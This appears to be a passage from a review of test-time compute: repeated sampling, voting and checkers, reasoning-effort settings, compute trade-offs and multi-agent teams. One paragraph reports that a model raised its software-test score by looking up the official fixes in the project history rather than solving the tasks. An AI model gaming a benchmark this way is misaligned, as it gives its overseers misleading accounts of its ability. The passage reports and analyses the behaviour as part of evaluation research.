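With 5 attempts per issue, the cheap model solved slightly more issues than two frontier models of the day for under a third of the price. With 250 attempts per issue it solved 56%, against 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But at the same price per attempt, the 250-attempt run would cost about $540 in total. Going from 5 to 250 attempts solved about 79 more issues at nearly $7 each, more than ten times what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost per solved issue. The cheap model's attempts were also checked with the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer fixing a new bug often has no test for it yet.

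Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, asked how large the model should be for a given budget. They used Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, with many attempts per question and a vote weighted by a learned scorer. At small budgets, many attempts by a small model gave the fewest errors. As the budget grew, the small models stopped improving and larger ones overtook them. The best size followed this line:

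**log₁₀(C) = 1.19 × log₁₀(N) + 2.03**

In this formula, C is the compute per question in FLOP and N is the number of parameters, not the number of attempts. If C grows a hundredfold, log₁₀(C) rises by 2, so log₁₀(N) rises by 2 ÷ 1.19, or about 1.68. The best model is then about 48 times as large (10^1.68). Each token takes 48 times as much compute, so only about twice as many tokens fit into the budget. Along this line, almost all of the extra compute goes into a larger model rather than more attempts.

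The fit supports this only loosely. Wu and colleagues show optimal sizes for budgets of 2^41, 2^44 and 2^47 FLOP, a 64-fold span, and their largest model is 29 times the size of their smallest. A hundredfold step goes beyond both ranges. The models were weak even for 2024, and the questions were grade-school arithmetic, so the line is a poor guide to choosing a model size today.

The budget in the formula also leaves out the compute used by the scorer, a 34B model. Wu and colleagues report the same compute for a given number of attempts whether or not they use the scorer. Reading an answer to score it takes about as much arithmetic as writing it with a model of the same size. Scoring one GSM8K answer therefore takes about 11 trillion FLOP, five times the smallest budget in the fit.

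Omitting the compute used for scoring matters for another finding by Wu and colleagues, that a 7B model specialized in mathematics matched its 34B sibling on MATH with about half the compute. An answer took 3.9 trillion FLOP from the small model and 19 trillion from the large one, so the small model made about 2.4 attempts for each one by the large model. If scoring adds 19 trillion FLOP to every attempt, the small model needs about 55 trillion and the large one 38 trillion, so by this rough estimate the large model uses less compute. A smaller scorer might restore the small model's advantage, but Wu and colleagues used the same scorer throughout.

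Developers can also plan for repeated sampling before they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sets the training compute and the number of attempts together. As its title indicates, it favors overtraining, which means giving a model more training text than the usual rule recommends for its size.

### From coverage to the answer the buyer gets

Extra attempts help much less when no program can check the answer. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer MATH problems and chose among its answers without using the known solutions. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the one a learned scorer rated highest, and taking a vote weighted by the scores. The largest gain in accuracy from any of these methods was from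 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, that method still chose a wrong answer on more than half of the problems even though at least one attempt was right.

Voting over more attempts can improve accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including a right answer. But the model's most likely answer is wrong, and a larger vote is more likely to select it. The chance that the vote is right drops from 30% with one attempt to about 17% with 64, and approaches zero as more are added. Wu and colleagues proved that, as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting converges exponentially fast to the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right.

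A learned scorer changes this limit. In the example, the right answer wins the weighted vote if the scorer gives it more than 4/3 of the weight it gives the wrong one. Wu and colleagues' 7B model got 30.0% of a MATH sample right with one answer, 41.0% with a plain vote over 32, and 43.5% with a weighted vote. In a test without unit tests, Hassid and colleagues ranked their 7B model's programs by the probability a language model assigned to them. Larger ranking models chose better programs, but the results were still worse than running a larger model once for its most likely answer.

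Right answers usually look different from wrong ones to a careful reader. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the 8B model's solutions to GSM8K problems that had ended in the listed answer, and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely got right. A better checker could therefore use the reasoning to help identify right answers. One of the exceptions shows that coverage can count a wrong answer as a success. The listed answer to one GSM8K problem was wrong, and the benchmark credited the 8B model for occasionally producing it, while the 70B model never did in 10,000 attempts.

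Multiple-choice questions inflate coverage even more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of its questions. But if a question has four options, 15 blind guesses will include the right one 98.7% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which explains why the vote did worse.

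Even a program that runs tests makes mistakes, and these matter more on harder tasks. Suppose the software keeps the first answer that passes the earlier checker, which accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a fraction p of attempts are right, the chance that the accepted answer is right is p ÷ (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)). That was five in six when 20% of attempts were right, but it falls to 17% when 1% are right and 2% when 0.1% are right. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes but don't change these odds. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right on tasks with a 1% success rate, the checker could pass only about one in 900 wrong answers. Tasks that take a small model thousands of attempts therefore need a nearly perfect checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs.

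The test suites in the 2024 experiments had flaws. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those problems out gave similar results. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct, for instance because several outputs were valid and the test accepted only one. On those problems, extra attempts help partly by giving the model more chances to pass by luck.

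Another model can check the answers, but it may share the first model's weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is larger for accurate models and for models from the same developer.

### Reasoning models and agents

Models in 2024 mostly wrote a short solution and stopped. A reasoning model can detect a mistake and start again within one attempt, which provides some of the benefit that used to come from repeated sampling.

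The old result holds up fairly well for models that don't reason. In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026) let Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B complete a piece of code six or seven times in the time the 32B version needed to do it once. They report that the small model on one chip did slightly better than the large one on four. However, they measured how closely the text resembled the original code, and code that resembles the original may not work.

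Reasoning seems to make voting less effective. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with reasoning on and off. On questions with open-ended answers, reasoning cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of what it had been. The models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong they agreed with themselves more, so a vote had fewer different answers to choose from. None of the 280 combinations of voting method, model and benchmark tested reliably beat a plain majority vote. Methods that weight votes by the model's confidence picked the same answer as a plain vote 98.5% of the time. A higher probability for the model's answer predicted that it was correct with reasoning off, but that it was wrong with reasoning on.

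Other studies of voting agree, with one exception. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that with modern models the gains level off after a few attempts and sometimes reverse, while the cost keeps rising in proportion to the number of attempts. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that voting over 64 attempts instead of making one lowers small models' accuracy on most hard science problems. Two measures that take little compute, agreement among the attempts and the model's uncertainty about each token, failed to show which problems were safe to vote on. The exception is *OMIBench* (2026), which finds that on Olympiad problems with several images, accuracy still rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of votes doubles.

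Having a model judge or rewrite its own work does not replace an outside check. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares plain voting with methods in which models of 1.5B to 7B parameters criticize and revise their answers or choose the best of eight answers. With the same number of tokens, none of these methods beat voting in any of four settings, and they did significantly worse in six comparisons.

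Yang and colleagues ran the most complete repeat of the 2024 comparison, testing five cheap reasoning models against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each task once. They used 350 tasks in four fields and counted the dollar cost of every model call, including calls to a judge. The table shows results for the strongest of the five, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, when it answered once and when it used up to four times as many tokens. On mathematics and code, the larger token allowance covered three attempts and a judgment by the same model.

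| Tasks | Opus 5.5, once | Flash, once | Flash, up to four times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 95.0%, $0.103 | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 |
| Programming (100) | 93.0%, $0.028 | 99.0%, $0.013 | 96.0%, $0.077 |
| Workflows in apps (160) | 92.5%, $0.097 | 48.7%, $0.020 | 50.6%, $0.026 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 43.3%, $1.93 | 10.0%, $0.31 | 10.0%, $0.44 |

Programming is still the small model's best field, but Flash won there with one attempt, which could include running the program on example cases, and more attempts did not improve its results. In mathematics, the extra attempts closed about half of the gap to Opus but cost more than Opus did. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours. At that rate, the three attempts and the judge would cost about $0.09, slightly less than Opus, but would still be eight points less accurate.

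Extra attempts are worth having when a reliable check takes little compute, and this is the 2024 finding that has held up best. Each programming problem came with a few public examples. When the other four models wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of these examples, they gained 4 to 15 points each, and none of the 500 results got worse. When a model judged three programs instead, results fell by an average of 8.6 points. Yang and colleagues then replayed the choice on the same sets of three programs. Using the public examples to choose gave a right program in 453 of 500 cases, while the judge chose one in 376. Misunderstanding the programs was a small part of the judge's problem. In 61 of the cases, it returned no usable choice, and keeping an available program would have given a right answer. The mathematics problems had no examples to test against. On those, a vote got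 182 of 292 right, and the judge got 186 once an available answer was kept whenever it returned no usable choice.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per attempt. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, costs $3.20 per million output tokens and Opus costs $20, but an attempt at a programming problem cost 10.3 cents with GLM-5 and 2.8 cents with Opus. At those prices, 2.8 cents buys at most 1,400 output tokens from Opus, while 10.3 cents buys about 32,000 from GLM-5. The 2024 papers assumed that several attempts by a small model would cost the same as one by a large model, which was not true for this pair.

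In the workflow and command-line tasks, agents work on apps and files. Yang and colleagues did not allow a fresh start after a bad action, so a copy could not make ten attempts and keep the best. Instead, they had the models draft several plans, choose one and carry it out once. This made almost no difference for Flash. With two of the other models, the extra stages usually failed before finishing (in 117 of 160 workflows with GPT-OSS-120B and 159 of 160 with MiniMax M2.5), so those results reflect these failures more than the value of planning.

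Whether true repeated sampling would help agents depends on how their failures are spread across tasks. On the 30 command-line tasks, Flash solved 3 at $3.07 per success and Opus solved 13 at $4.46, while the other four cheap models solved none. A company that can reset the machine and try again could save money by using Flash, but only on tasks that Flash can sometimes solve. Yang and colleagues ran each task once per setting, so we can't tell from their data whether Flash had a one-in-ten chance on every task or a good chance on three and none on the others. In the second case, the other 27 tasks would still be unsolved after a hundred attempts.

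## Longer thinking by a single copy

One longer attempt can succeed where fresh attempts fail, because the model builds on what it has already written instead of starting over.

### How extra tokens lead to better answers

A model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If a question needs more computation than that, a model that answers at once has to guess. A reasoning model can use intermediate steps to store a partial result, drop a failed approach, or check an answer. Developers train models to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with known answers and training reinforces the steps that led to correct ones.

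*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that on certain problems about whether two points in a network are connected, one long chain of steps can match an exponentially large number of short ones. Suppose, for example, that the way out of a maze passes ten junctions with two exits each, and every wrong exit soon leads to a dead end. A long attempt can back out of each dead end, so it needs at most twenty turns. A short attempt that has to guess every turn gets out once in 1,024 tries on average. An eleventh junction adds at most two turns to the long attempt but doubles the number of short attempts needed.

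### What reasoning effort controls

Companies offer longer thinking through settings such as low, medium, high and max. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that these settings work in different ways. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow a keyword in their instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 models stop reasoning when they reach a token limit. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for going over a token budget on each problem. None of these methods guarantees a particular number of tokens or a better answer to a particular question. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models on arithmetic problems and found almost no difference in length between low and high effort. The setting seemed to work more as an upper limit than as an instruction to think for longer.

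In agents, effort also changes how many steps the model takes. Sun and colleagues ran eight current models at several effort levels on mathematics, science questions, command-line tasks and software problems. On software tasks that it solved at every level, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high effort. Its reasoning got longer, and the number of calls to the model rose from about 15 per task to 28. Each call rereads the growing history of the work, so the cost of input tokens more than tripled. In the most extreme case, one model's highest effort level cost 42 times as much as its lowest on tasks that needed no extra effort.

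Turning reasoning off does not always save money either, because a little reasoning at each step can greatly reduce the number of steps. On tasks that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost 4.6 times as much.

A stronger model may also need less thinking. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software test while using 76% fewer output tokens. Even at twice the price per token, the larger model's output would have cost about half as much.

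### One long attempt or several short ones

A buyer with spare tokens can extend one chain or split the tokens among separate attempts and take a vote. One chain does better on the maze, but experiments on ordinary test questions found the opposite. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) prompted reasoning models to wait and think more after they had finished, which sometimes lowered accuracy. Splitting the same token budget among several chains raised accuracy by 10.1% compared with letting the model think normally. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and also found that separate attempts with a majority vote did better than repeated rounds of revision.

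*The Sequential Edge* (2025) found the opposite. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, revising one answer beat a vote among separate answers by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. The model was a version of Qwen3-30B that does not write long reasoning by default. This might explain part of the disagreement, because a reasoning model that has already tried several approaches and checked its answer probably has less to gain from being told to continue.

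Separate attempts are also faster, since a company can run ten copies at once, while a chain ten times as long takes about ten times as long to write. Sun and colleagues priced the wait at the average American wage, $33.54 an hour, which raised the cost of the software tasks at Sol's highest effort from $1.24 to $4.62. This estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is too high for anyone who leaves an agent to work alone.

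### How quickly the gains shrink

The cost-per-success formula from earlier also applies to thinking, with the length of the attempt as the cost. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two open 32-billion-parameter models to reason for a set number of tokens on 60 AIME problems. The software cut the reasoning off at the limit and added the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop early. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-32B, with tokens divided by accuracy in the last column.

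| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | about 1,800 |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | about 5,300 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | about 8,600 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | about 14,900 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | about 21,500 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | about 29,100 |

Increasing the length of an attempt sixteenfold, from 500 to 8,000 tokens, slightly less than doubled the accuracy. Short attempts are therefore the best value if checking is free and the buyer only wants right answers from a large supply of problems. If each check costs at least as much as 7,800 tokens, attempts of 8,000 tokens are cheaper per right answer than attempts of 500. Short attempts may also never solve the hard problems, which the average accuracy doesn't show. On another set of mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and 7,500 on the hardest.

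Zhou and colleagues emphasize the drop in accuracy at the end, but their numbers don't support it well. A fall of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem, which can't happen if the model answers each problem once, as they describe. They also count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right after 8,000 tokens, which should have lowered accuracy, but their table lists slightly higher accuracy at 16,000. The flattening is easier to believe because other work has found it too. *SubTokenTest* (2026), which tests how well models handle the letters inside words, found that accuracy levelled off between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens of thinking and then fell.

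Each right answer still costs more as current models think longer. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 AIME problems, five times each. A right answer cost $0.087 at high effort and $0.077 with the effort setting omitted.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can also get better answers by training a better model. The exchange rate between inference and training compute is the extra inference compute a model needs to match one trained with ten times as much compute. The exponent c in Epoch AI's formula for output, I × T^c, is this exchange rate in orders of magnitude.

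In an early measurement, reported in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Each program combined a neural network, which suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. A larger search is equivalent to longer thinking. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about 15 times less search, and this held down to a search of a single position. Jones had expected compute during play to improve results much more than the same amount of compute during training. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position.

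Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) extended the idea to language models in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for Epoch AI. Their rule is that a developer can use about one order of magnitude less training compute and one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute, and get the same performance on most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts. For work that breaks into steps, they expected that saving two orders of magnitude in training would require two to three more in inference.

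The amount of training compute that extra inference can replace depends on the technique. When answers are hard to check, repeated sampling could replace at most one order of magnitude of training compute, using 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. When answers are easy to check, as in programming or formal proofs, the limit might be three orders of magnitude of training for six of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in that figure because they had extended their curve to twice the range of their data. They also had too little data to estimate the exchange rate for chains of thought, and the rule predates the reasoning models people now apply it to. In Hex, extra inference could no longer replace training as programs approached perfect play.

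Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* simplifies the rule to a one-for-one trade, in which using 10 times as much compute for training lets a lab use a tenth as much for inference. A lab that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each and serve its users equally well with 20 units instead of 101. At this rate, an even split always uses the least compute. If 10 times as much training compute cut inference compute by somewhat more than a factor of 10, the best split would shift only slightly toward training.

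*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the rule on reasoning models, as part of a fellowship run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would be easy to get around if a model just under the limit could match much larger ones by thinking longer. Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results with estimates of training compute, grouped the models by training compute and tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

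To score 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens for the test, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but his own figures give a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders. The corrected rate is almost the same as the one Jones found in Hex and is near the bottom of Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

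These rates are also hard to compare because Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens and the earlier work counts compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that the compute for one use of a model grows with about the square root of its training compute. If so, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 3.2 times less for each token, and fourteen times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. This correction is rough, since models with the same training compute vary in how many parameters they use per token. It suggests that substituting longer thinking for training may take less compute than the 1.4 figure implies, at least at that score on that test. Ruiloba Portilla warns that there are few test results for each combination of training compute and tokens, and that most closed models' training compute is an estimate.

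He also grouped the models by the half-year in which they were released. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests they could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. But in every period the gains shrank as models used more tokens, and the models that used the most tokens usually didn't have the highest score. He found no consistent change over time in how fast scores rose with tokens. The curves join different models at different token counts, so part of the flattening may come from which models happen to write the most.

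### Extra tokens need a skill to work with

The exchange rate also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much training compute. It has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them on each token, while the smaller model has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion. A token from the larger model therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic.

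On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more. He suggests that the smaller model can use extra thinking on problems within its reach, while harder ones favor the larger model. The exact ratio means little, because he calculated each model's gain from just two points, low effort and high effort, and the ratio can become very large when the smaller model's gain is small. The smaller model uses about 30% less arithmetic per token, but it scored lower on every test whatever the number of tokens.

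In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, the less-trained model gained the least from thinking on the harder and longer tasks. This seems to contradict his conclusion that thinking replaces training most effectively on those tasks.

A study of word puzzles shows what a model can and can't gain from extra tokens. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) used 58 puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player has to find as many words as possible using only those letters and always including a particular one. Tuck and Verma scored the models from 0 to 1, crediting words on the official list and penalizing wrong ones.

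Turning on reasoning helped every model that was tested both with and without it. For the smallest, Qwen3-4B, the share of its words that were right rose by 45 percentage points, but the share of the official list that it found rose by only 8. Thinking mostly helped it throw out bad guesses. Raising the token limit from 4,000 to 16,000 then made almost no difference for the 4B and 8B models. The 14B model got worse, the 32B model improved slightly, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini improved throughout that range.

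The small models could reject words that broke the rules, but they couldn't come up with enough valid ones. More time to check a list doesn't add words that the model never considers. All the models tended to miss common words with unusual spellings. For example, 91% of human players found "data", but it was missing from 94% of the models' answers.

Qwen3-30B fits this pattern less neatly. It uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4B model, but its score rose from 0.058 to 0.310 when its limit went from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Tuck and Verma think it needs more steps because so few parameters are active. It also has far more parameters in total than the 4B model, so it may store more words to search for. Some of the gain may come from the cutoff itself, because the software interrupted unfinished reasoning at the limit and prompted the model for an answer.

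Frontier models can lack a skill too. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested several of them on 85 visual tasks. Raising OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort increased accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6%, but each task cost nearly 100 times as much and each right answer more than 20 times as much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. The models were getting the wrong information from the image, and further reasoning didn't correct it.

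### When more effort lowers accuracy

Extra thinking can waste compute without changing the answer, and it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks designed to show the second effect. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it thought briefly, but only 85% to 90% of the time when it thought for longer.

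DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped much more, from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements, but only when Gema and colleagues let it choose its own length and compared its shortest answers with its longest. A model may write more because it is already confused, so this doesn't show that the length caused the mistakes. The drop in Opus 4 is better evidence because it also appeared when they asked for more thinking. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so these results show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

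*CaveBench* (2026) tested models on 200 questions about physical devices shown in images. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Gemini struggled with the task at both effort levels.

Sun and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on current models. On the mathematics problems, which each model attempted ten times, the highest effort level was best or tied for best for seven of the eight models. Results on the agent tasks were less consistent. Of 89 command-line tasks, Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high, losing eight and gaining five. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high effort to 73.0% at its maximum. But the study ran each agent task only once per level, and a separate check with four runs found such reversals about as often as expected by chance. The command-line tasks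 also have time limits, which may count against an agent that thinks for longer.

Higher effort can also raise a score without making the model better at the work. In the original version of the software test, the project's history sometimes contained the official fix. Sol looked at the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% of the tasks at both levels. With only 44 tasks, a real gain of several points could have gone unnoticed, but most of the original improvement seems to have come from looking up the fix.

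Sun and colleagues recommend starting every task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check fails. On every model and test, this did at least as well as always using the highest effort. It also cost less in most cases, with a median saving of 25.3% on the mathematics problems and 15.5% on the corrected software test. But the comparison favors their method, which gets two attempts and a perfect checker, while the alternative gets one attempt. Two attempts at high effort might have solved more tasks, though at a higher price. Without a reliable check, the buyer has to choose the effort in advance. When they let the models choose it from the task description, the results were not consistently better than choosing at random.

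## Teams of copies, and mixing strong and cheap models

A copy that thinks for longer still works one step at a time and has to keep track of the whole task. A company can instead have several copies divide a task or criticize each other's answers, but it has to pay for the messages they exchange.

### What a team changes

In a typical team, a lead agent splits the task into parts, writes instructions for a worker on each part and combines the workers' reports. The workers can run the same model as the lead or a cheaper one. In a debate, another common design, several copies answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own.

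Each worker has its own context, the text a model can take into account at one time. A worker can read a hundred pages and report one paragraph, so the lead doesn't need to fit the hundred pages in its own context. Workers can also search in several places at once. But the lead uses tokens to write instructions and read reports, two workers may accidentally duplicate each other's work, and the lead may build on something that a worker got wrong.

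Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out what the messages cost in a debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in each round after the first, every agent reads the others' latest answers. The debate then uses as many tokens as this number of independent attempts:

**KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r**

Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls to the model. If the prompt and the answer each make up half the tokens in one attempt, reading one another's messages adds the equivalent of 20 more attempts, so the debate uses as many tokens as 35 independent attempts. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote among 35 separate answers, but many studies have compared debates with a single answer.

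### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favor of teams comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, usually three to five, which search the web at the same time and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so this relative gain could mean a rise from 10 to 19 or from 50 to 95.

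One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by splitting the companies among subagents, while the single agent looked them up one at a time and failed. This is close to an ideal case for a team because the lookups don't depend on each other.

The 90.2% gain came with a larger budget. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. If those averages cover similar tasks, a team uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. If the score is also a success rate, the team gets about half as many successes per token (1.9 ÷ 3.75), so the same number of tokens would support fewer quality-adjusted workers on questions that a single agent can sometimes answer. Cheaper subagents offset some of this. A team still makes sense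 when a single agent can't answer at all, or when each answer is valuable or expensive to check.

Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. These figures are correlations, and they come from a different test than the 90.2%. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling the older model's tokens. A buyer who can get the newer model at a similar price per token should therefore upgrade before adding copies.

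Early versions of the system wasted a lot of work. The lead sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave the vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic added instructions for the lead to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. It also ran subagents and their tools in parallel, which cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for teams at the time, since fewer of their parts are independent.

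### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

A team's advantage over one answer combines the effects of making more attempts and of discussing them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two using results by Choi and colleagues for 14 pairs of models and tests. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among five copies' first answers, before any discussion, 74.7%, and a debate among the five copies 71.5%. The discussion used extra tokens and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

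Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then reviewed nine published studies with 516 team configurations. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons for which the study also reported the result of repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies set out to test claims about teams skeptically, so this average probably makes teams look worse than they are in general.

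*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports the most direct test with equal tokens. It compares a single agent with five team designs on two sets of multi-hop questions, using models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. Multi-hop questions require linking several facts, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and another agent combines the results. The table gives accuracy averaged over models and question sets.

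| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the 100-token results because that limit leaves almost no room for reasoning. At every other limit, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best, but its margin over debate was small and close to zero by 5,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set, debate scored higher than the plain single agent at every limit of 500 tokens or more.

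The limit doesn't count the messages agents read, which favors the teams. Agents also don't have to use the whole limit, and the single agents used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams did. The single agent's real cost advantage is therefore larger than it appears from the table.

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, tested a wider range of tasks. They rebuilt six published team designs on the same software and compared them with a single agent, which could also call a search helper. Every system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks.

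| System | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

EvoAgent, which tries variations of its agents' instructions, was the only team to beat the single agent overall. It answered about 100 more tasks correctly per run, but 65 of those came from one of the ten benchmarks. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and was less accurate.

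The last three teams used fewer tokens than the single agent because Fu and colleagues set the same step limits for every system, not the same token budget. If checking is free, these teams are the better value. Jarvis solved about 80 tasks per million tokens, compared with about 32 for the single agent. Many of the tasks were probably easy, and a single agent with a lower step limit might have saved as many tokens.

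The ranking also changed with the task and the model. On GAIA, a set of questions that involve web searches and reading files, Jarvis reached 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the open model Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent. They ran each of these tests only once. They also ran GPT-4.1 on GAIA inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which creates its own helper agents as it goes. This setup got 66.7% right with 53,000 tokens per task, while the single agent used 460,000. The tools and limits differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the helpers, but it suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the number of agents.

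### The information-loss argument and its limits

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M a message that one agent writes from C for another to read. Since M depends on Y only through C, a theorem called the data processing inequality says that

**I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)**

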